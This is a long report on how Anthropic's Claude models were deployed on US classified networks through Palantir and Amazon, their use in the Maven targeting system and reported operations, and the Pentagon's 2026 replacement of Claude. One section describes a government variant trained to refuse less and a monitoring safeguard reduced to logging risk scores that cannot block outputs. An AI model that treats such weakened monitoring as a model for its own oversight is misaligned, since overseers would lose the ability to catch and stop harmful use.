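Anthropic announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that it was offering Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet through Amazon's marketplace for the intelligence agencies and through GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government customers. Best of AI, an aggregator, dates the announcement to June 26, 2024 (*Expanding Access to Claude for Government*, 2024). Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet to the public 114 days earlier, on March 4.

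The models Anthropic offered on June 26 were already behind its public service, where it had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on June 20. The version gap at the announcement was about three and a half months. Anthropic named no customer or classification level, so June 26 is the date of an offer, not of first availability on a classified network.

Some agency may have started using Claude earlier. In July 2025 Anthropic said its first federal deployments had been in national security and had begun "more than a year ago", meaning before mid-July 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, lists as undisputed that intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. Neither account identifies the first agency or the model version.

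### Claude in Palantir's secret environment

On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform, which connects language models to an organization's data. The models ran on Amazon's cloud in a Palantir environment accredited at IL6, the level for secret data. The companies said Claude had become accessible on the platform "earlier this month", which means between November 1 and November 7.

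Microsoft had spent 18 months building its air-gapped system for GPT-4. Palantir and Amazon already had a working system, and the installation needed roughly these steps:

1. Anthropic supplied a finished model. Its role in putting models on Pentagon systems ends when it hands them to the department or a prime contractor, as the court found.
2. Amazon's SageMaker, an accredited service for running machine-learning models, hosted it. Nobody had to design a new data center.
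3. Palantir's environment supplied the security controls. Its IL6 accreditation already covered many of them.
4. The cloud provider and the Pentagon tested the model. They do this before approving any new Claude model for operational use, according to the court's account, which does not separately describe the 2024 installation.
5. Palantir connected the model to its platform, where it already had cleared staff, government users and links to their data.

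Testing the model was probably the largest task that had to start from scratch. The rest of the work relied on approvals and working relationships that Palantir and Amazon had acquired over years. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that companies familiar with public-sector contracting had a head start.

Working directly with the government on classified projects could have been a slow route for Anthropic. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support such projects. The court order gives no dates for the vetting, so it may have finished before or after Palantir installed Claude. Either way, a laboratory can supply a model through a cleared integrator without first building and staffing its own classified service.

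DISA approved Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, a new cloud service, at the secret level in early February 2025, about three months after Claude became available through SageMaker. The comparison is unusually close because Palantir wanted both for the same platform. It is good evidence that adding a model to an accredited environment can be faster than accrediting a new service, but it is only one comparison, and neither group of companies has published the date it applied.

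Claude moved more slowly onto unclassified networks. Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025) dates the IL4 and IL5 approvals to June 2025, seven months after Claude reached a secret network. The approvals covered Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock FedRAMP High*, the approved versions were Claude 3 Haiku and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released Claude 4 to the public in May, 11 months after the newer of these two.

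A more sensitive network does not necessarily mean a longer wait, because the wait also depends on which approved platform a supplier can use. Anthropic has since relied on Palantir for unclassified work too. Anthropic's *Claude for government* describes a product that runs inside Palantir's FedRAMP High boundary, the set of systems that Palantir's approval covers.

### Claude Gov

Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic adapted for national security customers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025) dates the public announcement to June 5, 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* states that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed the models. The court dates the Pentagon's use, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, to March 2025.

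Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product as saying that Claude Gov could operate in top-secret environments. Anthropic had already worked with the Energy Department in 2024 to evaluate a model in a top-secret environment, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). That evaluation was not mission use, and there is no public date for analysts' first use of Claude on a top-secret network.

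The government version differs from the public one partly in its training. Anthropic describes a fine-tuned version of Claude for classified networks. Anthropic says this version refuses less often when users give it classified material, and that it is better at:

- understanding intelligence and defense documents;
- working in languages and dialects that matter to national security;
- interpreting cybersecurity data for intelligence analysts.

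Refusals can make an approved model useless for some jobs. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. An intelligence agency could expect more refusals, since its ordinary work involves secret documents, weapons and hacking.

Monitoring also differs. The commercial service has real-time safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. The safeguard on Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block an answer or alter the model's behavior, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

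Claude's terms of use became looser. In June 2024 Anthropic allowed selected agencies to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity. It kept its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 the terms for the Pentagon's partner platforms permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing those terms and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

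Anthropic limited the 2024 exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a category in its system for matching safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. This condition could have lengthened the version gap, because agencies could not have used a more capable model placed at a higher level on the same terms until Anthropic changed its policy, even if the government had already approved the model.

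### What Anthropic disclosed about testing

Anthropic wrote that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". It did not publish the test results with the announcement or name the public model it based Claude Gov on. For its public models, Anthropic normally publishes system cards, which describe the tests and their results.

Safety test results for a public model do not fully apply to the government version, because Anthropic deliberately changed when the model refuses, and refusal is one of the things those tests measure. Anthropic reported that the UK's AI Safety Institute tested the public Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its findings with its American counterpart. Those findings are weak evidence of how a version trained to refuse less would behave with classified files.

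The lawsuit revealed more about how the government tests Claude. Testers give each new model prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with those of other models and of people. The Pentagon and the cloud providers run these evaluations without Anthropic's supervision, and Anthropic responds to their feedback. The court order does not include the scores or the length of the tests. Anthropic told the court that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance, the two uses it prohibited.

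Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The replacement must go through the same tests, even if the integrator is already accredited.

### Two ways to count the lag

Anthropic released its first Claude model on March 14, 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. The table shows the lag both from that date and from the release of the version that agencies received.

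| Event | Date | Model | Time since that model's release | Time since the first Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to intelligence agencies through Amazon | June 26, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 114 days | 470 days |
| First availability on Palantir's secret-level platform | November 1–7, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 134–140 days | 598–604 days |
| First reported Pentagon use of Claude Gov | March 2025 | Base model not named | Unknown | About 24 months |
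| IL4 and IL5 approval on Amazon Bedrock | June 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | About 12 months | About 27 months |

For the secret network, the lag is about four and a half months counted from the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 20 months counted from the first Claude release in March 2023. The longer figure includes the 464 days before Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released, when no reform of security approval could have made that model available. But an analyst who wanted a Claude model in March 2023 had to wait the full 20 months for access on this platform.

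Anthropic was responsible for part of the longer wait. The company says it began building partnerships and seeking regulatory approvals for government work in 2023, so neither the product nor the route to government customers was ready when the first Claude came out. The first Claude was also a weaker model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Measured from the release of Claude 3 Sonnet, which belonged to one of the two model families that Palantir installed, the lag is 242 to 248 days.

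The short figure is also somewhat uncertain, because Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name on October 22, 2024. If Palantir installed the upgrade, the lag would be only 10 to 16 days. The first version seems more likely, since it was still the one Amazon had approved for sensitive unclassified work the following June, but the companies' announcement does not establish which version Palantir installed.

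Claude's advantage over GPT-4 nearly disappears when both are measured from March 2023. Claude took about 600 days to become available on an accredited secret network, and Azure OpenAI took 674 days to receive its top-secret approval, a difference of about ten weeks between networks with different security requirements. Palantir's route quickly moved a recent model onto a classified network, but it did not give the government an approved frontier model much sooner after the technology first appeared.

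Claude Gov's lag can't be calculated without knowing which model Anthropic based it on. If the March 2025 version was based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on February 24, the Pentagon received it within five weeks. If it was based on the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lag was more than eight months.

### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and called this a mistake regardless of the department's dispute with Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was defending the switch to other suppliers, so he had a reason to stress the danger of the old arrangement. But Anthropic's complaint supports his basic claim, citing the New York Times to describe Claude as the only frontier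 model on the department's classified systems.

That claim is too broad if "on classified systems" means installed or available, because GPT-4 had been on a top-secret cloud since May 2024, and by February 2025 Microsoft had approval to offer OpenAI's models for both secret and top-secret work. The claim could still be true if it means in use. Agencies had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft, but there is no public record of the Pentagon relying on them for classified work before 2026.

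Scientific American called Claude "by public accounts" the first large language model operating inside classified systems. Microsoft had installed GPT-4 six months before Claude became available on Palantir's accredited platform, but Microsoft's copy was still awaiting accreditation at that point. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), claimed that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on classified networks. That fits the record if one credits the GPT-4 installation to Microsoft rather than OpenAI, though Anthropic also depended on other companies to host its model.

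NPR's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reported that officials announced clearance for xAI and ChatGPT on classified systems only after the dispute had begun. Microsoft's approvals in 2025 had already covered a cloud service through which agencies could reach OpenAI's models, so the officials may have meant new arrangements with the laboratories or particular products.

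No official has explained in detail why the Pentagon relied on Claude alone. The most likely reason is that Palantir built Claude into software that military staff already used, including Maven, and Anthropic then adapted it to their work. Agencies could use GPT-4o through Azure OpenAI after its approval in January 2025, but an office still had to connect the model to its own files and applications or pay a contractor to do so.

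The integrator's route also made military users dependent on a single supplier. Michael pointed out that this supplier might have fallen behind the frontier, leaving them with an inferior model. Getting new Claude versions quickly would not have helped them if another laboratory had taken the lead.

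## Language models in Maven and in operations, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, three months before Claude reached Palantir's secret-level platform, Brig. Gen. John Cogbill told a conference that "AI is tricky because models can have hallucinations," according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. Cogbill, deputy commander of the XVIII Airborne Corps, gave the Maven Smart System a grade of C. The corps, a rapid-deployment headquarters, had been developing Maven in exercises since 2020.

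Every 90 days, the corps tested Maven's algorithms and asked the technology companies to rework them. Although "hallucination" now usually refers to language models' false statements, Cogbill's example came from image recognition, where the software labels an object as a tank and an analyst confirms it. The 90-day cycle therefore doesn't show how often the Army updated language models, which the corps was only beginning to try. *75th USARIC AI Team partners with XVIII Airborne Corps during Code-a-Thon 24* (Chlosta, 2024) describes Army Reserve soldiers spending two weeks that summer using language models to automate assessments from public information.

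Eighteen months later, the press reported that Claude had been used in two military operations. These reports are the best public evidence that American forces have used a frontier model on missions. But officials often credit "AI" with results that Maven's older image recognition and data tools could have produced without a language model.

### Maven before language models

Project Maven began in 2017 with drone video. Analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching it, according to Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to a House subcommittee in May. Google was an early supplier but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

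In the Maven Smart System, image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video for objects such as vehicles and draw a box around each one for an analyst to confirm. The system puts these detections on one map with radar data, signals intelligence and the positions of friendly forces. By 2024 the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. On the same screen, a user can pick a target, compare available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Stanley said staff used to do this in eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand.

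None of this needs a language model. The software fits into a staff process that Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) outlines from reporting by Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

1. A commander asks for targeting options in a particular scenario.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools.
3. A specialist, the weaponeer, matches targets with available munitions.
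4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff write the orders for the units that will fly.

Maven can shorten several of these steps. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

### Results from the XVIII Airborne Corps

The corps developed Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. In the first one, in December 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite imagery, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile launcher, which hit the tank. This "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. By August 2024, Cogbill said, the corps could do it in under a minute. In the published accounts, he does not define when the timing starts and ends, so the two times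 may not cover the same work.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study from the same Georgetown center as Carroll's, is the source of the best-known figure on Maven. It reports that the corps matched the most efficient American targeting cell of the Iraq War with about 20people, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise.

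The team wanted to explain how the corps had built Maven, so it did not run a controlled comparison. The study gives no figures to support the claim that the two cells performed equally well. The Iraq cell also worked in a real war, against an enemy who moved and hid, while the corps was running exercises.

Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, gave a much smaller estimate on a podcast, saying that planning an Iraq-sized operation with Maven took a tenth as many people. The Ukrainian site Hvylya, relaying an article in The Economist, traces this figure to a classified study. Both estimates could be right, because planning a war involves much more than running a targeting cell. But outsiders cannot check either one, and O'Callaghan has a stake in Maven's reputation.

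Probasco's team finished its interviews about nine months before Claude reached Palantir's secret-level platform. The study attributes the gains to image recognition, direct access to satellite data and a digital workflow. Frontier language models therefore did not contribute to the drop from 2,000 people to 20.

### What a language model adds

Language models run in Maven through Palantir's AI Platform, which added Claude in November 2024. Claude therefore probably became available in Maven in late 2024 or soon afterwards, though no public record gives the exact date. Defense One notes that Palantir's platform already offered some AI models before Claude reached classified networks, so Claude may not have been the first language model there.

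A language model lets people ask Maven questions in plain English. For example, an analyst might ask which bridges trucks crossed overnight. The language model would turn the question into a search, Maven would return the trucks that image recognition had already found, and the language model would summarize the results. Palantir published a similar example in March 2026, in which users could ask about detections from another company's AI system. Image recognition may mistake a bus for a truck, and the language model may misreport a correct count, so a careful analyst has to check the pictures as well as the summary.

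Palantir's documents, which CSIS reviewed, describe several other uses. Staff can ask questions about files they upload, set up assistants that draw on their organization's data, and build small programs without writing code. They can also search a library of the rules for sharing intelligence with allies, which is normally a slow process. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson for her book on the project that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help develop courses of action, the alternative plans a staff offers its commander.

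There is little evidence on how much time this saves. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats the estimate but does not explain how the official arrived at it.

In April 2026, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, part of the XVIII Airborne Corps, used language models adapted to military doctrine in a realistic exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Its commander, Col. Ryan Bell, said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that the brigade could send out a warning order, the early notice that lets units start preparing, within half an hour of receiving the division's order. He said its battalions had their orders and defenses ready 72 hours early, and that AI processed more than 25,000 battlefield reports in ten days.

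Bell's staff did not use the models to develop courses of action, however. He said the models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and that this work needed experienced officers. He thought AI could help test a plan once people had written it. His account covers one exercise with no comparison group, and he does not name the models or say whether they ran in Maven. But he had no obvious reason to invent the limits he described, and they are evidence against the common claim that language models are ready to plan battles.

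### The raid in Venezuela

On February 13, 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that American forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. It said the military had accessed Claude through Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and the Pentagon, the White House, Anthropic and Palantir did not immediately respond to its questions (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026).

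Anthropic then said it "cannot comment" on any specific operation, according to Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026). A spokesperson also told Reuters that the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon. This does not contradict the earlier report, which concerned a question Anthropic had put to Palantir.

Claude's role in the raid is unclear. According to Small Wars Journal, the Wall Street Journal reported that AI-enabled targeting helped with the bombing of several sites in Caracas, but this does not mean that Claude did the targeting. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026) relays an Axios account that Claude helped to "plan and execute" the operation, which could mean anything from summarizing reports on Maduro's guards to choosing what to bomb. CSIS mentions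 only an "unspecified Palantir system", so the staff may not have worked in Maven.

If the reports are right, the first documented mission use of Claude came about 14 months after it became available on Palantir's secret-level platform, and about 18 months after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are upper limits for Claude as a family. The lag for the version used in the raid could be much shorter, but no account names that version. CSIS dates the raid to February, the month of the newspaper report, which would add a month to any lag calculated from that date.

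### The air campaign against Iran

The evidence from Iran is stronger. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, in a campaign the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and the Pentagon's data platform had "enabled" these strikes. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI could do hours or days of his planners' work in seconds.

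Both men were describing AI or Maven in general, and Stanley's written statement does not mention Claude. The connection to Claude comes from newspaper reports. *USA käytti Iranissa uutta sotatekoälyä*, from the Finnish outlet Verkkouutiset, says the Washington Post's sources reported that Maven and Claude together gave the military precise target locations and ranked them by priority. The Wall Street Journal gave a similar account.

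Defense One disputes this impression. It argues that Claude helps to coordinate Maven's other tools and models rather than recommending targets itself, and that the functions for combining data and assessing damage are older than any language model. The accounts may be partly compatible. A user who asks Claude for the most urgent targets and receives a ranked list could easily say that Claude ranked them, even if another part of Maven did. Nobody can tell how much judgment the language model contributed without a description of how the software works internally.

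It is fairly certain, however, that a language model was in heavy use. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reported in April that Claude supplied Maven's plain-language functions, and Michael confirmed in September that the Pentagon had since moved Maven to other models. The Pentagon also measured part of Maven's activity in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A spokesperson said the daily peak rose by 4,425 percent during the campaign and reached about 20 billion tokens, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). If both figures describe the same peak, the peak before the increase was about 440 million tokens.

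Maven had just over 50,000 users that May, so 20 billion tokens in a day would be roughly 400,000 per user. A heavy individual user of commercial AI uses up to 250,000 a day, according to Breaking Defense. People typing questions probably did not produce all that traffic, and bulk processing of intelligence reports is a more likely source. DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* reports that Stanley gave a much lower figure, 894 million tokens a day, for "agentic workflows", in which a model carries out several steps on its own. The 20 billion figure may be a one-day peak for every kind of use, but the Pentagon did not explain the difference.

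Token counts do not show how staff used the answers. The spokesperson said Maven can sift intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war. The public record therefore supports the claim that the military used a language model for missions in Iran, but it does not show which decisions the model affected.

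### How much faster the strikes became

Stanley wrote in his statement that Maven and the data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also wrote that the time needed to synchronize targeting in Central Command's region had fallen "from weeks to hours". He did not define either measure, but the first may refer to a single step and the second to the whole process.

Stanley also said that, by Army teaching, a standard fire support cell can handle 13 or 14 targets a day, while the forces in Iran were striking more than 1,000, AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* reports. But 13,000 targets in 38 days average about 340 a day, and after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate that Newsmax cites. He was also comparing one cell with an entire air campaign, in which many staffs worked at once.

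The first day is a poor test of how quickly Maven finds targets, because intelligence staff can build target lists long before a war. The strike rate also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready. In September, Stanley acknowledged that the war had shown the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

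Fielding a model soon after its release can give commanders a useful tool without improving their strategy. Faster targeting did not decide the Iran war, and Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in November. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

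### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Commentators soon asked whether AI had selected the school. Week in Worcester, a local news site, quoted a Pentagon logistics programmer who said the department had built a Claude-based system into many operational decisions, but the programmer's statement did not connect Claude to the strike.

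According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, American officials told the New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. According to preliminary findings reported by Defense One, the school building had once been part of the Iranian military base next door and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the military designated the school as a target.

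The reported findings concern outdated intelligence and do not establish whether Maven or Claude ever processed the record. Defense One goes further and argues that Maven had made targeting faster than people could check it. That is possible, but if the school had been on a target list for years, speed did not cause the original mistake. Haste could only explain why nobody caught it in time, and investigators would need to establish when staff last reviewed the target and how much time they had to check it.

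### Computing power on classified networks

The war also showed that a shortage of computing power can limit the use of models even after they have security approval. "Compute is a bottleneck," Stanley said in May. He said his biggest fear was whether the department could keep up with its own users, rather than the adversary. A commercial service can often send extra demand to another data center, but a classified network can use only the chips already installed inside it, so a sudden rise in use leaves people waiting or forces the operators to ration access.

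In his statement to Congress, Stanley described the AI Arsenal, the department's plan for computing centers of three sizes. National centers of more than 100 megawatts would train large models on classified data, regional centers of more than 10 megawatts would serve the commands, and portable units of up to one megawatt would work near the fighting, even without a connection. He said the department would no longer wait three to five years for new infrastructure, but would use existing commercial capacity while building its own. Commercial data centers can be attacked, however, as they were early in the war, when Iran fired drones and missiles at centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

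A shortage of chips can lengthen the lag even when officials approve a model quickly. The new model may need chips that the existing one is using, and testing the two side by side requires enough for both. The most urgent missions may then get the new model well before it is widely available.

### From experiment to program of record

Maven's user base grew quickly. CSIS put the number of users at more than 20,000 in May 2025, Stanley at over 50,000 in May 2026, and Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, at more than 100,000 that September. Palantir claimed that the number doubled every six months, which would have meant 80,000 users by May 2026. If all these figures were counted in the same way, growth was slower than Palantir claimed between May 2025 and May 2026, and faster over the following summer.

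All the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, now use Maven for intelligence and operations data. In September 2025 the Marine Corps bought a license that gives every Marine access, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). Many Maven users may look only at the map or the logistics data, so the number of users does not show how many use a language model.

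On March 9, 2026, ten days into the Iran campaign, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg decided to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, an approved program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. He ordered its oversight to move to the CDAO within 30 days. The NGA had previously managed Maven's image-recognition work, while the CDAO paid for licenses and ran the text functions. One part of the original project had already become a program of record at the NGA by 2024, but the Smart System had relied mostly on temporary and experimental funds. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management system.

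Stanley told Congress that traditional programs of record are better suited to scale than to speed, and that earlier ones often delivered technology that was already obsolete. Maven may avoid this problem if its managers can replace the language model without rebuilding the platform. Palantir says its software works with models from many companies, although Michael stressed in 2026 that integrating a new model into classified systems takes a lot of work.

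Stanley said in September that going from an open call for proposals to an authority to operate could take 18 months, according to Defense One. A laboratory whose model enters through Maven can skip much of that time.

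## Replacing Claude on classified networks in 2026

On February 27, 2026, Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, including in Maven. On October 5, 220 days later, the Pentagon said it had stopped. Because the decision has a public date and rival models were already on the market, the episode is an unusually direct measure of how long a military takes to replace one frontier model with another.

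These were poor conditions for an experiment, though. The United States and Israel began striking Iran the day after Hegseth's order, and some of the people who had to replace Claude expected the government to settle with Anthropic before they finished.

### The dispute over terms

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. DW reports that Amodei warned Hegseth about the risks of untested AI in autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon argued that technology companies should not dictate matters of warfare. A company has a practical reason to insist on such limits if it considers its model too unreliable to fire weapons on its own, but commanders also have a practical reason to reject them if they can't be sure the model will carry out a lawful task.

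Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday, February 24, and gave him until Friday evening to agree, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would remove Claude from military networks, or keep it there by invoking the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to adapt the model to the military's needs.

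Anthropic refused, and on Friday Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth issued the formal determination on March 3. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

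Hegseth's first statement, quoted in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), had gone further and forbidden military contractors "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, effective immediately. Read literally, this would have cut Palantir off from Anthropic at once, although the Pentagon had given itself six months to keep using Claude, mostly through Palantir's software. After the formal notice, Microsoft concluded that it could still work with Anthropic on non-defense projects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*.

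OpenAI, which gained from Anthropic's exclusion, has published similar limits. Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added guardrails on surveillance after a backlash inside and outside the company. In July, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies may have worded their limits differently, or differed over who decides when a use breaks them, but outsiders would need the full contracts to tell.

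Michael later described Anthropic's terms as much broader, telling CNBC in November that they prohibited "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's 2024 policy did ban designing weapons. But Claude was running in Maven, a battlefield management system, so it seems unlikely that a strict ban on such applications was in force.

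### The replacement suppliers

In mid-February, the Pentagon was using ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok only in unclassified settings and was still negotiating with their developers over classified use. An official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government applications, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), a senior official said disentangling from Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass". These admissions are credible because the officials were threatening to drop Anthropic and had an incentive to make replacing Claude sound easy.

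OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. The date of xAI's agreement is less certain. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that three other laboratories were still negotiating on February 19, and according to NPR's account of Anthropic's lawsuit, xAI's clearance was announced after the dispute had begun.

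OpenAI had a head start because Microsoft already had approval to offer OpenAI's models on classified networks. A laboratory without an approved service there would probably have needed longer.

On May 1, 63 days after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on IL6 and "IL7" networks. The companies were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (the owner of xAI), Reflection, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Edwards reports that the department said it wanted to prevent vendor lock-in, or dependence on a supplier that is costly to leave. The list includes cloud providers and a chipmaker as well as model developers, so not every agreement necessarily provided a replacement for Claude.

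The agreements did not give analysts immediate access to the new models. On June 8, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Vincent reports that Michael said in September that getting several models was now the department's first priority, because the leading laboratory could change every month or even every week. If two models are already approved for the same network, the Pentagon can move work between them without waiting for a new accreditation. Staff would still have to adapt and test whatever they had built around the first model.

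### What a swap involves

Most of the time needed to replace a model goes into the work before and after installation. Installation itself takes minutes, according to Scientific American, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones."

Security reviewers must approve the replacement before it runs on a classified system. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Another contractor said that recertifying systems that ran on Anthropic's products could take months.

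If the Pentagon's account is right, it beat Saunders's estimate by about five to 11 months. It has not described the approvals, but it was most likely faster because officials treated the new models as replaceable parts of systems that already had an authority to operate. Saunders was estimating the time needed to replace a whole system.

Palantir and the Pentagon's own developers also had to rewrite prompts, the instructions that software sends to a model, because a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. Suppose an application asks Claude to pull the place, time and unit from each intelligence report and return them in that order. If the new model puts the time first, the next program may file the report under the wrong place. A developer then has to find the fault, change the prompt and retest the application on reports whose correct answers are known.

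Maven contained many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks), some of which developers had built with Claude Code. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. In March, Reuters could not determine how long that would take. Pentagon developers also faced losing the agents they had created to sift through large amounts of data.

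Users need time to learn a new model's weaknesses. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which prompts it handled badly and which answers to double-check. Kahn feared that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, would get slightly worse at first, because people would check for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Staff with the most customized workflows had the most to relearn. Staff can therefore work less reliably than before even after the technical replacement is complete.

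After the order, some offices had no adequate substitute for Claude while they waited for a replacement. By mid-March, according to a Pentagon official, staff were using programs such as Microsoft Excel to do by hand some of the searches through large datasets that Claude had done for them.

### Reluctance to switch

Part of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the switch from Claude because they were still building workflows with it. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to another supplier and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it later.

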